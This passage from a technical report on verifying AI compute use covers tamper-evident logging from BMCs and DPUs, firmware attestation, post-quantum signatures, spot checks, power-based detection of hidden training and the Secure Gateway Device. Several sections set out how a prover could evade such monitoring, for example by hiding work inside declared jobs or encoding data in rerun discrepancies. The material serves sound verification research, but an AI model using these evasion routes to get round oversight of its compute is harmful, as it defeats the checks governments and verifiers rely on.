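This is probably the best check for an OpenBMC system, if the manufacturer publishes its additions. It is less useful for closed firmware such as BlueField's. In 2019, Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues reported that even major cloud providers often had to install large firmware files signed by hardware makers without seeing the source code. A laboratory could compile such firmware under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hash, but the verifier would then have to trust the laboratory.

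Public release logs address the risk that a maker might sign a special version for one customer. The maker adds the hash of every release to a public log that nobody can edit without detection, and the verifier rejects any firmware whose hash is missing from it. The log arranges the hashes in a tree, so a proof that it includes a given release needs only about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, for a log of a million releases.

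A dishonest maker could still log a harmful release and hope that nobody examined it. But it could not keep the release secret, and its signature would remain as evidence. Several independent parties would have to watch the log, because the log's operator might otherwise show different versions of it to different people.

### The Caliptra root of trust

These remedies all depend on the first stage measuring the firmware correctly. In most chips, outsiders cannot inspect the design of that stage. Caliptra is an open-source alternative that chip makers can build into their products, including processors, network cards and BMCs.

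Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter and starts in less than 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that develops it. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. CHIPS Alliance (2025) says that auditors have examined Caliptra's circuit design, ROM and firmware under the S.A.F.E. program.

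Each Caliptra chip starts with a unique secret. Caliptra combines this secret with the hash of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestations. Modified firmware therefore leads to a different key, which doesn't match the original certificate. Caliptra can also sign SPDM responses for other parts of the same chip.

The open design's specification does not cover how a factory makes the chips or how it protects the secrets while loading them. It also excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip's package. A verifier could read the whole published design and still lack proof that a particular chip contains it.

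Few verifiers could use Caliptra on existing BMCs. *AST2700 Enablement Guide* describes it as part of ASPEED's newer BMC chip, the AST2700, and ServeTheHome lists it among that chip's new features. Supermicro's current boards and the BlueField-4 card use the previous generation, the AST2600. Caliptra is part of the chip itself, so a software update cannot add it.

### Updates that need two signatures

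Caliptra's specification also calls for both the manufacturer and the device's owner to sign firmware updates. The owner can then refuse a suspicious update from the manufacturer, but cannot install its own version without the manufacturer's signature. This covers both the second and third meanings of independence, as long as the owner and the manufacturer do not cooperate. It would not protect against a company that uses its own chips in its data centers, or a government that could give orders to both the owner and the manufacturer.

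A verifier could share control of the owner's signing key. Cryptographers have methods for splitting a key so that both parties must take part in each signature. The prover and the verifier would each review an update and then sign it together. The verifier would have to check how the device stores the owner's public key, because a prover who could replace that key could install updates without the verifier's approval.

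Existing devices could support part of this arrangement. On a BlueField card, the parties could add a joint certificate for the operating system and remove the others. NVIDIA's guide recommends keeping the company's certificate because NVIDIA signs some of the kernel modules the card needs, so if the parties removed it, they would have to sign those modules themselves. They would also need to take the start-up menu password and control of the card's BMC away from the prover, who could use either to switch off the check. On a BMC built to Engel's design, the joint key could go in the second position, with a seal over the jumper, but the server maker would still control the first program.

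The prover and verifier might disagree about urgent updates. The prover would not want to leave a serious flaw open for weeks while a foreign government reviewed the fix, but the verifier would not want every update labeled urgent. They could agree that the prover may install an emergency fix with only the manufacturer's signature, and that the verifier will treat records made after the fix as unconfirmed until it has reviewed the new version. Each side would also need a protected backup of its part of the key, because losing either part would make further joint updates impossible.

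Joint signing is more practical for a small recording program than for a whole operating system. A verifier might review a few thousand lines of code in days, while a Linux system has millions of lines and needs frequent fixes. A recording program that rarely changes would also lead to fewer disputes.

### Aging signatures

AI servers may stay in use for years, and their root keys usually last as long as the hardware. If someone learned to forge the signatures a chip accepts, the owner could not simply install a new key. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Ounsworth (2025) proposed calling this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later".

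The traditional signature schemes are RSA and elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA. An attacker with a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge signatures under both. Post-quantum schemes rely on different mathematical problems, which cryptographers expect to remain hard even for such a computer.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The announcement is a reason for verifiers to find out which cryptographic schemes their BMCs and DPUs use, and which of those an update could replace, but it is no basis for treating any particular device as compromised.

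#### What current devices use

The AST2600 checks the first program it runs with RSA keys, according to *Secure Boot & Image Signing*, a tutorial for BMC developers. The keys go into one-time programmable memory, so the owner cannot move to another signature scheme later.

NVIDIA says that operators of BlueField cards can add RSA-2048 or ECDSA-384 keys for the operating system. The key whose hash is in the fuses is separate, and a verifier should ask NVIDIA which signature scheme it uses.

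NIST estimates the strength of RSA-2048 at 112 bits, meaning that an attacker using known methods on ordinary computers would need roughly 2¹¹² operations to break it. Under Caliptra's threat model, anything below 128 bits counts as no protection. An attack at 128 bits would be about 65,000 times harder. This rule is cautious, and missing it does not mean that anyone can forge RSA-2048 signatures today. But NVIDIA's guide includes an example command that creates an RSA-2048 certificate valid for 36,500 days, or about 100 years, which is far longer than anyone should expect to rely on RSA-2048.

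Expiring certificates can also cause trouble. Sample output in the guide includes a Microsoft certificate from 2011, which expired in June 2026. Start-up firmware generally ignores expiry dates, so loaders that Microsoft signed with the old key should keep working. But a card without the replacement certificate would reject loaders signed only with the new key, and an operator might then switch off the signature check to get the card running.

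Caliptra 2.0 can hold both an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key from the manufacturer. If a chip required both signatures, an attacker would have to break two unrelated schemes. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes a later version from Microsoft and its partners that also includes quantum-resistant cryptography.

#### Moving to post-quantum signatures

On December 2, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. According to gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, and told organizations to plan to replace equipment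 where necessary.

Slides from the NSA recommend two schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware. Both depend on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. Each key can make only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice, because that could let an attacker forge signatures. An LMS key limited to 1,024 signatures would last almost 20 years at one firmware release a week, but a DPU that signed a log entry every second would use it up in 17 minutes.

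ML-DSA, a NIST standard without this limit, would suit frequent log signatures better. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum method for attacking the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, found that the method needs far more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the method does not break the current standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to this work.

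CIRG still recommends using the highest security level a system can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each scheme easy to replace. Easy replacement conflicts with a verifier's interest in keeping the prover from changing the root key. A manufacturer could partly resolve this conflict by fixing two public keys in the chip, one for LMS and one for ML-DSA, and requiring a valid signature for each.

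#### Old records

A broken signature scheme would also cast doubt on records from earlier years. Someone who could forge a DPU's log signatures in 2032 could produce a false log dated 2027. The verifier could still detect the forgery if it had received a hash commitment to the real log in 2027, because the false log would not match the commitment. Records that existed only on the prover's equipment would have no such protection.

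A forged firmware signature is a more immediate danger, because a prover could use it to install modified software. Attestation might still reveal the change, since the modified software's hash would differ from the reference value, but only if the stage that measures the software is genuine and the identity key's signature scheme is still secure. A verifier should therefore record the signature scheme for each key separately, including the keys that certify the device's identity.

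## Turning readings into evidence a verifier can check

A verifier may examine a reading months after a BMC or DPU took it, and the prover could change the reading in the meantime. If the device hashes and signs the reading and sends the result out, the verifier can detect changes made after that point, but not changes made earlier.

### From a reading to a commitment

Suppose a DPU records once a minute how much data a server has sent. The invented record below has the fields a verifier would need.

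| Field | Value | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Card 017-A | Records from another card |
| Restart number | 12 | Undeclared restarts |
| Record number | 48,211 | Deleted or repeated records |
| Time | 2026-11-03, 02:15:00 | Backdated records |
| Reading | 1.2 GB sent in the past minute | Undeclared transfers |
| Previous record's hash | 7e1c… | Changes to earlier records |

The device should create the record from its own measurements. *SADRA* (2026), a paper on access control between networked machines, explains that a SmartNIC can keep security-critical data out of the host's reach while still accepting the host's requests. A recorder needs the same separation, so the host can send traffic through the card but cannot edit the record of that traffic.

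Each record gets a number one higher than the last. If someone later deletes a record, its number will be missing. The numbers also show the order of the records even if the clock is wrong.

The timestamp comes from the device's clock, which the prover may be able to change. The verifier's own recorder should therefore log when each message arrives, which shows that the record existed by then. As in attestation, the verifier could also send a new random number every few minutes for the device to include in its next record, so the prover cannot prepare records in advance.

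The device then links the record to the one before it by hashing the record with the previous hash, much as a TPM combines measurements.

Changing record 500 changes its hash and every later one. But a prover that controls the whole log can recompute those hashes to produce a valid chain. The prover can also cut records off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, notes that a shortened chain is still valid. The verifier therefore needs the latest hash and the number of records from an independent source. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar attack on an earlier logging system that stored its integrity tags unencrypted. An intruder could delete the latest entries and restore an older tag that matched the remaining ones.

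A signature shows that the record came from someone with the device's log-signing key. One signature on the latest hash covers every record before it, so the device does not have to sign each record. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, 2010) is a standard for ordinary system logs that puts the hashes of up to 99 messages in one signed block.

Finally, the device sends the verifier its latest hash, the number of records, the time and the signature. These total about 112 bytes, so sending them every second would use less than 10 megabytes a day. A fixed schedule protects the prover because, as nacicankaya notes, a compromised device could otherwise leak secrets through the timing of its messages.

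The commitment has to go to someone other than the prover. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud customers' logs with hashes but relies on Amazon to run the service honestly. That assumption fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

Until the commitment leaves the device, anyone who controls the device can change the record. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for collecting security evidence, makes a commitment every 1,000 records in its tests and claims to detect only changes made afterward. A DPU that produced 385 records a second would reach 1,000 in under three seconds, but a BMC that produced one a second would take nearly 17 minutes. A verifier should therefore set a maximum time between commitments instead of a number of records.

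### HardLog and the delay before protection

In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) measured how short this delay can be with a logging device they built from a small computer board and a solid-state drive, which cost about $60 each. The device connects to a Linux host by USB, adds entries only to the end of its log, and deletes them only on a command from an administrator with the right key.

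Sending every entry separately would slow the host because each message adds a fixed overhead. HardLog therefore makes programs wait only for 11 kinds of system call (a program's request to the operating system) that attackers often use, such as starting a program or changing its permissions. For 33 others, such as reading a file, the program continues immediately and the entry is sent afterward. In a stress test with a 1-megabyte buffer, those entries reached the device within 15 milliseconds. A 10-megabyte buffer raised the maximum delay to 83 milliseconds.

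Real programs ran 6.3 percent slower on average. Some individual system calls slowed much more, with added time of up to 6.9 times their normal duration, compared with up to 14.8 times for Linux's standard audit tool.

Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, needed about five milliseconds to load and run a simple attack that overwrote part of the host's memory. They also compared seven sets of logging rules with 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel. The best set covered an average of 15.4 percent of the system calls in each attack. Their system, OmniLog, records every system call and protects its log entry before the call proceeds. It slowed real programs by an average of 3.2 percent on an Arm machine and 3.6 percent on an x86 one.

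OmniLog is fast because it keeps new entries in a protected part of the host's own memory, under software with more privileges than the operating system. This protects well against an intruder, but the host's owner could probably replace that software. HardLog's separate device is closer to what a verifier needs, but it is only a prototype, and its code has been in a read-only archive since August 2025.

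Like the Nitro logging system, both assume that the host is honest until an attacker takes it over, so they don't cover a host run by the prover. Gandhi and colleagues call any entry made after a takeover "worthless". BMCs and DPUs avoid part of this problem when they record their own measurements, and HardLog's methods for storing entries safely are still useful for them.

### Signs of missing or altered records

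| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Possible tampering | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing number | Message lost on the network | Deleted record | Ask for the record again and compare it with the signed hash |
| Repeated number, same contents | Automatic resend | Old record sent again | Time of arrival |
| Repeated number, different contents | Software fault | Copied key, or storage restored from an older copy | Inspect the device |
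| Numbering returns to 1 | Restart | Restart to erase unsent records | Restart number and the BMC's power log |
| Clock jumps | Clock correction | False dates | Time of arrival |
| New hash does not follow from an earlier commitment | Damaged storage | Rewritten history | The prover's full log |
| Unknown signing key | Replaced card | Another computer posing as the card | Register of identity keys |

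A missing number is fairly easy to resolve. Under Kelsey's standard, a later signed block contains the hash of each message, so the verifier can tell which messages never arrived. If the prover supplies the missing record and its hash matches, the verifier can accept it.

Two different records with the same number and valid signatures are much harder to explain, because a working device would never sign both. The verifier should stop relying on that device until an inspector examines it.

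Arrival times help a verifier distinguish a clock change from a gap in recording. Suppose the timestamps on records 48,211 and 48,212 are an hour apart. If the records arrived one minute apart, the clock changed. If they arrived an hour apart, the recorder probably stopped, and the verifier needs another source, such as power readings, for that period.

### Restarts, failures and replacements

After a restart, the device should increase its restart number by one and link its first new record to the last record before the restart. It must therefore store the number and that last record's hash in non-volatile memory. Kelsey's standard allows a device that cannot guarantee a rising number to always report zero, but a verifier should not accept such a device.

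A sudden power cut can break the chain without any tampering, because the latest hash may exist only in memory. Ahmad and colleagues criticize earlier systems for raising false alarms after ordinary crashes. Their design needs about a second of backup power, which a capacitor could supply, so that the device can save its last entries. A recorder on a BlueField card would need something similar, since files written just before a power cut can be empty after a restart. Frequent commitments also limit the damage, because only records made after the last commitment left the device are in doubt.

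HardLog refuses new entries when its storage is nearly full instead of overwriting old ones, and the host pauses any program that would create a new entry. An attacker therefore cannot erase old entries by flooding the log. A DPU could apply a similar rule by blocking the server's traffic until there is space. The prover would have a strong reason to keep space free, but a fault in the recorder could cut off service to customers.

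If the connection to the verifier fails, the device should keep recording and send the backlog later. If half of a BlueField-3's 32 GB of memory were free, one card could hold about 12 days of records at 1.3 GB a day, the rate in the 256-GPU example below.

Those records would be weaker evidence, because someone who controlled the device could rewrite them before the connection returned. *Secure audit logging with tamper resistant hardware* describes a partial solution for logs of how people use copyrighted material. The solution uses an iButton, a small security chip in a metal case, to protect the log offline and add timestamps that users cannot forge. A BMC or DPU would need comparable hardware to protect its records during a long outage.

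A prover could also fake recorder failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's figures for training its Llama 3 model, or about one every eight days for 256 GPUs. Recorders may fail more or less often than GPUs, but a prover whose recorders failed every night would need to explain why. An agreement could set a limit on missing time and treat anything above it as a failed check.

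Replacing a card also means replacing its identity key. Kelsey warns that an attacker who intercepts a device's key information could substitute another key and sign altered messages. An inspector should therefore register the new key at the server itself. The new card's first record should include the last hash that the verifier received from the old card. The prover should keep the old card under seal until the verifier has collected any unsent records.

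### Storage for a group of 256 GPUs

In the earlier inference example, 256 GPUs send customers about 385,000 tokens per second. In the worst case, each token travels in its own packet. If the recorder stores a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte timestamp for every packet, the daily total is:

385,000 × 40 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 1.3 terabytes

Storing one hash for every 1,000 packets reduces this to 1.3 gigabytes a day, or about 490 gigabytes a year. An ordinary drive could hold several years of records.

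The prover has to keep the original data either way, which at 250 bytes per token is 8.3 terabytes a day. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a higher output per GPU, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit at 1.26 million terabytes a year. They estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Compression and more efficient message formats could reduce the amount of data considerably.

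Larger groups save space but make each check take more work. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the prover would have to reproduce the whole month to show the hash was correct. The prover also needs an index of what each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and the model sends one answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover needs both answers to reproduce that hash.

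Hashing packets in groups also protects customers' privacy. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier with the hash of a one-token message could try every token until one matched. Unpredictable details in the message, such as the exact time, might prevent this. Cankaya and colleagues say that hashing 100 packets together prevents it even without such details.

The verifier could check one record without downloading the whole log by using a tree of hashes like the one in public release logs. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes such a system for event logs. The example produces 33 million group hashes a day, so each proof would take about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. The log's operator can also prove that the current log is consistent with an earlier version. In the paper's tests, the system handled more than 1,750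 events per second, compared with the 385 this example requires.

### Spot checks

The verifier cannot practically check all 33 million records a day, but it can check a random sample. For each sampled record, the prover supplies the original data to a secure set of computers. These computers recompute the hash and check that the data fits the declared work, for example by rerunning the model on the same prompts.

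As explained earlier, if a fraction *p* of the records is false, the probability that *k* random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The number of checks needed rises as false records become rarer.

| False records | Checks for a 96% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 32,000 |

Spot checks are therefore good at finding widespread misreporting but poor at finding a single false record. In this example, 0.1 percent of a day's records is about 33,000 groups, or up to 33 million tokens. If only one group were false, 3,200 checks would have about one chance in 10,000 of finding it.

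The verifier could spread the checks over time, making 100 a day for 32 days. The chance of catching the prover is still 96 percent if it misreports at the same rate throughout, but falls to about 10 percent if it misreports 0.1 percent of the records on only one of those days.

The prover must commit to all of its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could provide accurate records for the checks and falsify the rest.

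The formula also assumes that the records are complete. If a server sends data through a port with no recorder, the verifier has no record of that traffic to choose, and all 3,200 checks could still pass. Cankaya and colleagues make the same assumption about their design, which works only if all the cluster's communication goes through the monitored links. The verifier therefore needs the packet counts and port inspections described earlier.

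### Checking a claim that GPUs are idle

Power readings can reveal some work that network records miss. Suppose the prover declares 240 of the 256 GPUs busy and 16 idle. The busy GPUs draw 700 watts each. The prover secretly runs the other 16 for a week, and each draws 600 watts more than when idle.

Secret work: 16 × 600 watts × 168 hours = 1,613 kilowatt-hours

Declared work: 240 × 700 watts × 168 hours = 28,224 kilowatt-hours

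The secret work uses 5.7 percent as much energy as the declared work. A verifier who sees only the pooled total could easily miss it, because BMC and switchboard readings on the Summit supercomputer differed by 11 percent on average.

Separate readings for each server make the secret work obvious. Each server has eight GPUs, and the prover has declared 30 servers busy and two idle. The table covers only the power drawn by the GPUs, with an assumed 100 watts for each idle GPU.

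| | Expected GPU power | Actual GPU power | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 servers | 169.6 kW | 179.2 kW | 5.7% |
| One server declared idle | 0.8 kW | 5.6 kW | 600% |

Even a sensor with a large error could distinguish 0.8 kilowatts from 5.6. The prover would have to falsify the readings of both servers' BMCs, and an outside meter could expose that. For instance, if a rack held three busy servers and a fourth falsely declared idle, the rack's GPUs would draw 22.4 kilowatts instead of the expected 17.6, or 27 percent more.

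### Undeclared work inside a declared job

The prover could avoid this check by leaving the 16 GPUs idle and hiding the work on the 240 busy ones. Diverting the busy GPUs for four minutes of every hour would provide 2,688 GPU-hours a week, the same as running the 16 GPUs full time.

Their power draw could stay at the declared level of about 700 watts. Flow records would show the same servers connected to the same customers. If the secret work used the declared model, the storage records might not change either. nacicankaya notes that recording storage traffic can help detect an undeclared model being loaded, but not extra use of a declared one.

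The results could leave the cluster inside ordinary answers. A verifier rerunning a model has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a prover could encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At 385,000 tokens per second, that is 38,500 bits per second, or 2.9 gigabytes in a week, if the prover controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would reduce this amount, and they report that DeepSeek has released software that does this with apparently little loss of speed.

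Much faster power measurements could help detect hidden training. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and took 10 million samples per second. The method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on previously unseen models. Gargiulo then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and an improved detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them.

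Kimpson (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson hid training by alternating it with inference, and a detector trained only on readings from idle GPUs and declared inference caught all 188 episodes, taking a median of three seconds.

A BMC could not supply such measurements, because a GPU's own sensor produces only about 10 power values per second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo's probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the GPU itself, and its test data includes 59 training jobs disguised as inference or non-AI work. These readings would be easier to collect, but they pass through firmware and software that the verifier would also have to trust.

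False alarms could be a problem on a large cluster. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate, separate detectors on 240 GPUs would raise about 650 a day. The verifier could use the alarms to choose which records to check first. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the method, so the verifier would have to supervise the period in which the detector learns what is normal.

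The detector would probably not catch undeclared inference, because it treats inference as permitted work. To find it, the verifier would have to account for the GPUs' time. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful reruns can show that a cluster had no spare capacity for hidden work. That requires knowing how fast the declared job can run on the same hardware, and a prover could deliberately understate the speed. Secret work that ran for four minutes in every hour would take 6.7 percent of the GPUs' time, which would fit within the margin of error if the verifier's estimate of that speed were uncertain by 10 percent.

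## Whether distrustful parties could rely on these components

Signed records and random checks help only a verifier who has good reason to believe that the BMC or DPU was working properly when it made the records. Who might have tampered with the device depends on the verifier's situation.

| Verifier | Adversary | Who holds the hardware | Independence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | A tenant with full control of the host | The provider | From the host |
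| Assessor inside a company | The company's managers or staff | The company | From the host and the owner |
| National regulator | The company, perhaps with help from a supplier | The company, within reach of the regulator's inspectors | From the host and the owner, and sometimes the maker |
| Rival state | A government and its domestic companies | The other state | From the host, the owner and the maker |

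### A cloud provider

Existing components suit a cloud provider well, because the tenant controls only the host. If the BMC and DPU pass the isolation tests, the tenant should not be able to change the records they keep. Amazon already uses its Nitro cards in a similar way.

The provider's main difficulty is that the records may reveal little, because a tenant can encrypt its traffic and run its work in protected virtual machines. But suppose a tenant rents 250 eight-GPU servers and says it uses them to answer customers' questions. If the BMCs show the power draw of all 250 servers rising and falling together, and the DPUs record little outside traffic but large writes to storage every few hours, the provider would have good reason to ask whether the tenant was training a model.

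A government could ask cloud providers to report such findings, but it would then depend on companies that earn money from the tenants. A provider that trains its own models would also be reporting on itself.

### An assessor inside a company

An assessor has to guard against the company being assessed, which owns the hardware, but usually has less to fear from the hardware's maker. NVIDIA, for example, would gain little by signing false firmware to help one customer mislead an assessor. However, a company that designs its own network cards could sign such firmware itself.

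The assessor does not need perfect security. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses a model from cryptography in which the adversary wants to avoid exposure. (Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an AI safety research group, and also publishes as nacicankaya.) In this model, cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

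If a false record had a 20 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the company ten times what it gained by lying, the company would lose on average.

Falsifying a BMC's records would also require people to change the firmware, install it and keep the other logs consistent. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose staff interviews and whistleblower programs as separate layers of verification. A company could still limit the deception to a small, loyal team.

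An assessor may have no legal power to continue if the company withdraws. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes self-regulation as voluntary, with pressure from customers, investors and reputational risk. The assessor should therefore receive hash commitments continuously and store them outside the company, so that earlier records can still be checked if the arrangement ends.

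### A national regulator

A regulator can usually enter the building, fine the company for false records and order it to run its DPUs in a particular mode. These powers make up for some of the technical weaknesses. A regulator could also require seals on the cards, a joint signing key for the recording software and unannounced isolation tests.

Whether the regulator needs protection from the maker depends partly on where the maker is. An American regulator might be able to make NVIDIA show its source code to an independent laboratory, while a European regulator would probably have less leverage. If a company makes its own DPUs, the regulator needs a separate source of evidence, whichever country it is in.

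### A rival state

For an agreement between rival states, Cankaya assumes that each government works with all of its domestic companies. The prover wants to hide forbidden work, and the verifier wants to steal model weights, code and data.

Under this assumption, one side would object to a BlueField card whichever country it was installed in. A Chinese verifier would distrust NVIDIA's firmware in an American data center, and a Chinese operator could suspect that a card in its own data center was being used to spy for the United States.

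Inspecting the chip would not rule out sabotage. Cankaya cites research on sabotaging a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Even an electron microscope would have trouble detecting the change. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that a full examination of an advanced chip would destroy it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, but not the ones that will be used.

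According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust when checking warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A BlueField card runs a full Linux system, so it's a poor candidate for a device that distrustful parties could both rely on.

### What verification proposals say about DPUs and BMCs

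The main proposals for verifying AI agreements would use hardware in similar positions to DPUs and BMCs, but they do not rely on the ones already in servers. The closest exception is Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of repurposing network cards and removable BMC modules.

Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor beside each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Their executive summary does not mention DPUs or BMCs. A DPU running Argus and Astra has some of the secure processor's functions, since it can read the host's memory and set the rules for GPU network cards, but it has no enclosure that could destroy the chip.

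Another option is to limit the speed of links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else, fast enough for text answers but too slow for the data exchanged in a large training run. An operator could set this limit on a DPU but could also remove it later. Slower cables and ports would be easier to inspect than a DPU setting.

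Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce commitments to a cluster's work. One uses the confidential-computing features of current AI chips, and the other puts new verification hardware in the network. They think engineers might be able to build and deploy such hardware after several months of focused work, because it can have a narrow purpose and use older manufacturing methods. The two sides could even manufacture it together. But they say the cost and difficulty of deploying the network approach at scale are uncertain. Their executive summary mentions "networking equipment" but not DPUs or BMCs.

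Baker and colleagues' proposal comes closest to using an existing DPU, since one option for its network-tap layer is to replace or modify a server's network card. Taps there would handle roughly 100 gigabytes per second, compared with terabytes per second for taps on an individual chip's links. Network cards also have more open specifications and are easier to replace. But these taps would miss the data that GPUs exchange inside the server. To measure power, Baker and colleagues suggest separate electricity meters instead of BMC readings.

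nacicankaya lists commercial network cards that already serve as recorders. Napatech's SmartNICs can capture two 200-gigabit links without losing packets, and financial firms use them for trading surveillance. These cards use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture. An FPGA can do a fixed task such as hashing without a general-purpose operating system, which makes it easier to review than a DPU.

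More recent work also favors separate devices. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on the outline of a first system, in which neither side would have to trust the other's chips. It would combine devices that fit into existing data centers with a group of computers that check the evidence. The parties would tightly limit the data leaving those computers.

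None of these devices could find a data center that the prover had not declared. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says governments benefit from knowing where AI chips are, how they're used and what the resulting AI systems can do. DPU and BMC records mainly help establish how the chips are used.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device is the most detailed alternative to relying on a DPU. It would hash all data entering or leaving an AI cluster. Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the work began at an Apart Research challenge. Cankaya and colleagues later published the full design.

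In Cankaya and colleagues' example layout, equipment near the building's edge decrypts customers' requests and passes them to the servers over an internal network. The gateway goes between that equipment and the internal network, where it can hash readable text. A large site would probably need several gateways, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips.

An answer leaving the cluster would pass through these steps:

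1. **Preparing random numbers.** The prover and verifier each choose a number and commit to it before revealing it. The gateway combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each has to commit before learning the other's number.
2. **Rewriting headers.** A component called an active warden replaces header fields that the sender could have chosen freely. It uses the random numbers for some fields and fixed values for others, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right connection.
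3. **Evening out the timing.** The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. **Hashing the content.** The verifier's processor computes one hash for each group of packets.
5. **Retiming the hashes.** A processor that the prover controls forwards the hashes on its own schedule, so that the verifier's processor cannot send secrets through their timing.

Headers need this treatment because even a small choice can carry information. A client outside the cluster could send one hidden bit per request by choosing between two port numbers. At 1,000 requests per second, that would be about 10 megabytes a day.

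#### How each side checks the other

Optical splitters let the two sides check these steps. A simple splitter is made of glass fibers fused together so that part of the light goes down each branch. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

One splitter gives the prover a copy of every hash that the verifier's processor sends. The prover recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic, so if the verifier's processor sends anything else, it will not match the recomputed hash. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the prover's retiming processor forwarded the hashes unchanged. Both sides also watch the active warden's output to confirm that it used the agreed random numbers.

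Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and the simple optical parts. The design also does not rely on a DPU's clock, because both sides record when each hash arrives.

### The cost of network taps

nacicankaya estimates the cost of network taps at different points in a data center.

| Tap location | Method | Estimated share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| External links | Hash all traffic | About 0.01% |
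| Storage network | Hash all traffic | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between GPUs | Record a random sample | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | Modify the switches or other chips on the link | No figure, but probably high |

The estimate for external links assumes a site with 200,000 GPUs. Their answers would produce about 600 gigabits of traffic per second, but the estimate allows for 100 times as much. The site would need about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, which convert between electrical and optical signals, at $450 each:

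150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

For comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost about $9.3 billion, according to Epoch AI. Even if the equipment cost 50 times what nacicankaya estimates, it would come to about 0.5 percent of that. But the estimate covers only materials, not engineering, guards, inspections or the computers that check the evidence.

Copper links are harder to tap because a passive splitter cannot copy an electrical signal. To tap NVLink inside a 72-GPU rack, the verifier would need NVIDIA to modify its switch chips, or another manufacturer to modify the chips that clean up signals on the cables. nacicankaya expects either change to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

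### The monitored building and remaining leaks

The gateway works only if data has no other practical way out. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the facility but do not design that monitoring. They say it would have to cover who enters the data center, which devices they touch, how the taps are connected, and whether servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also check random samples of the optical parts.

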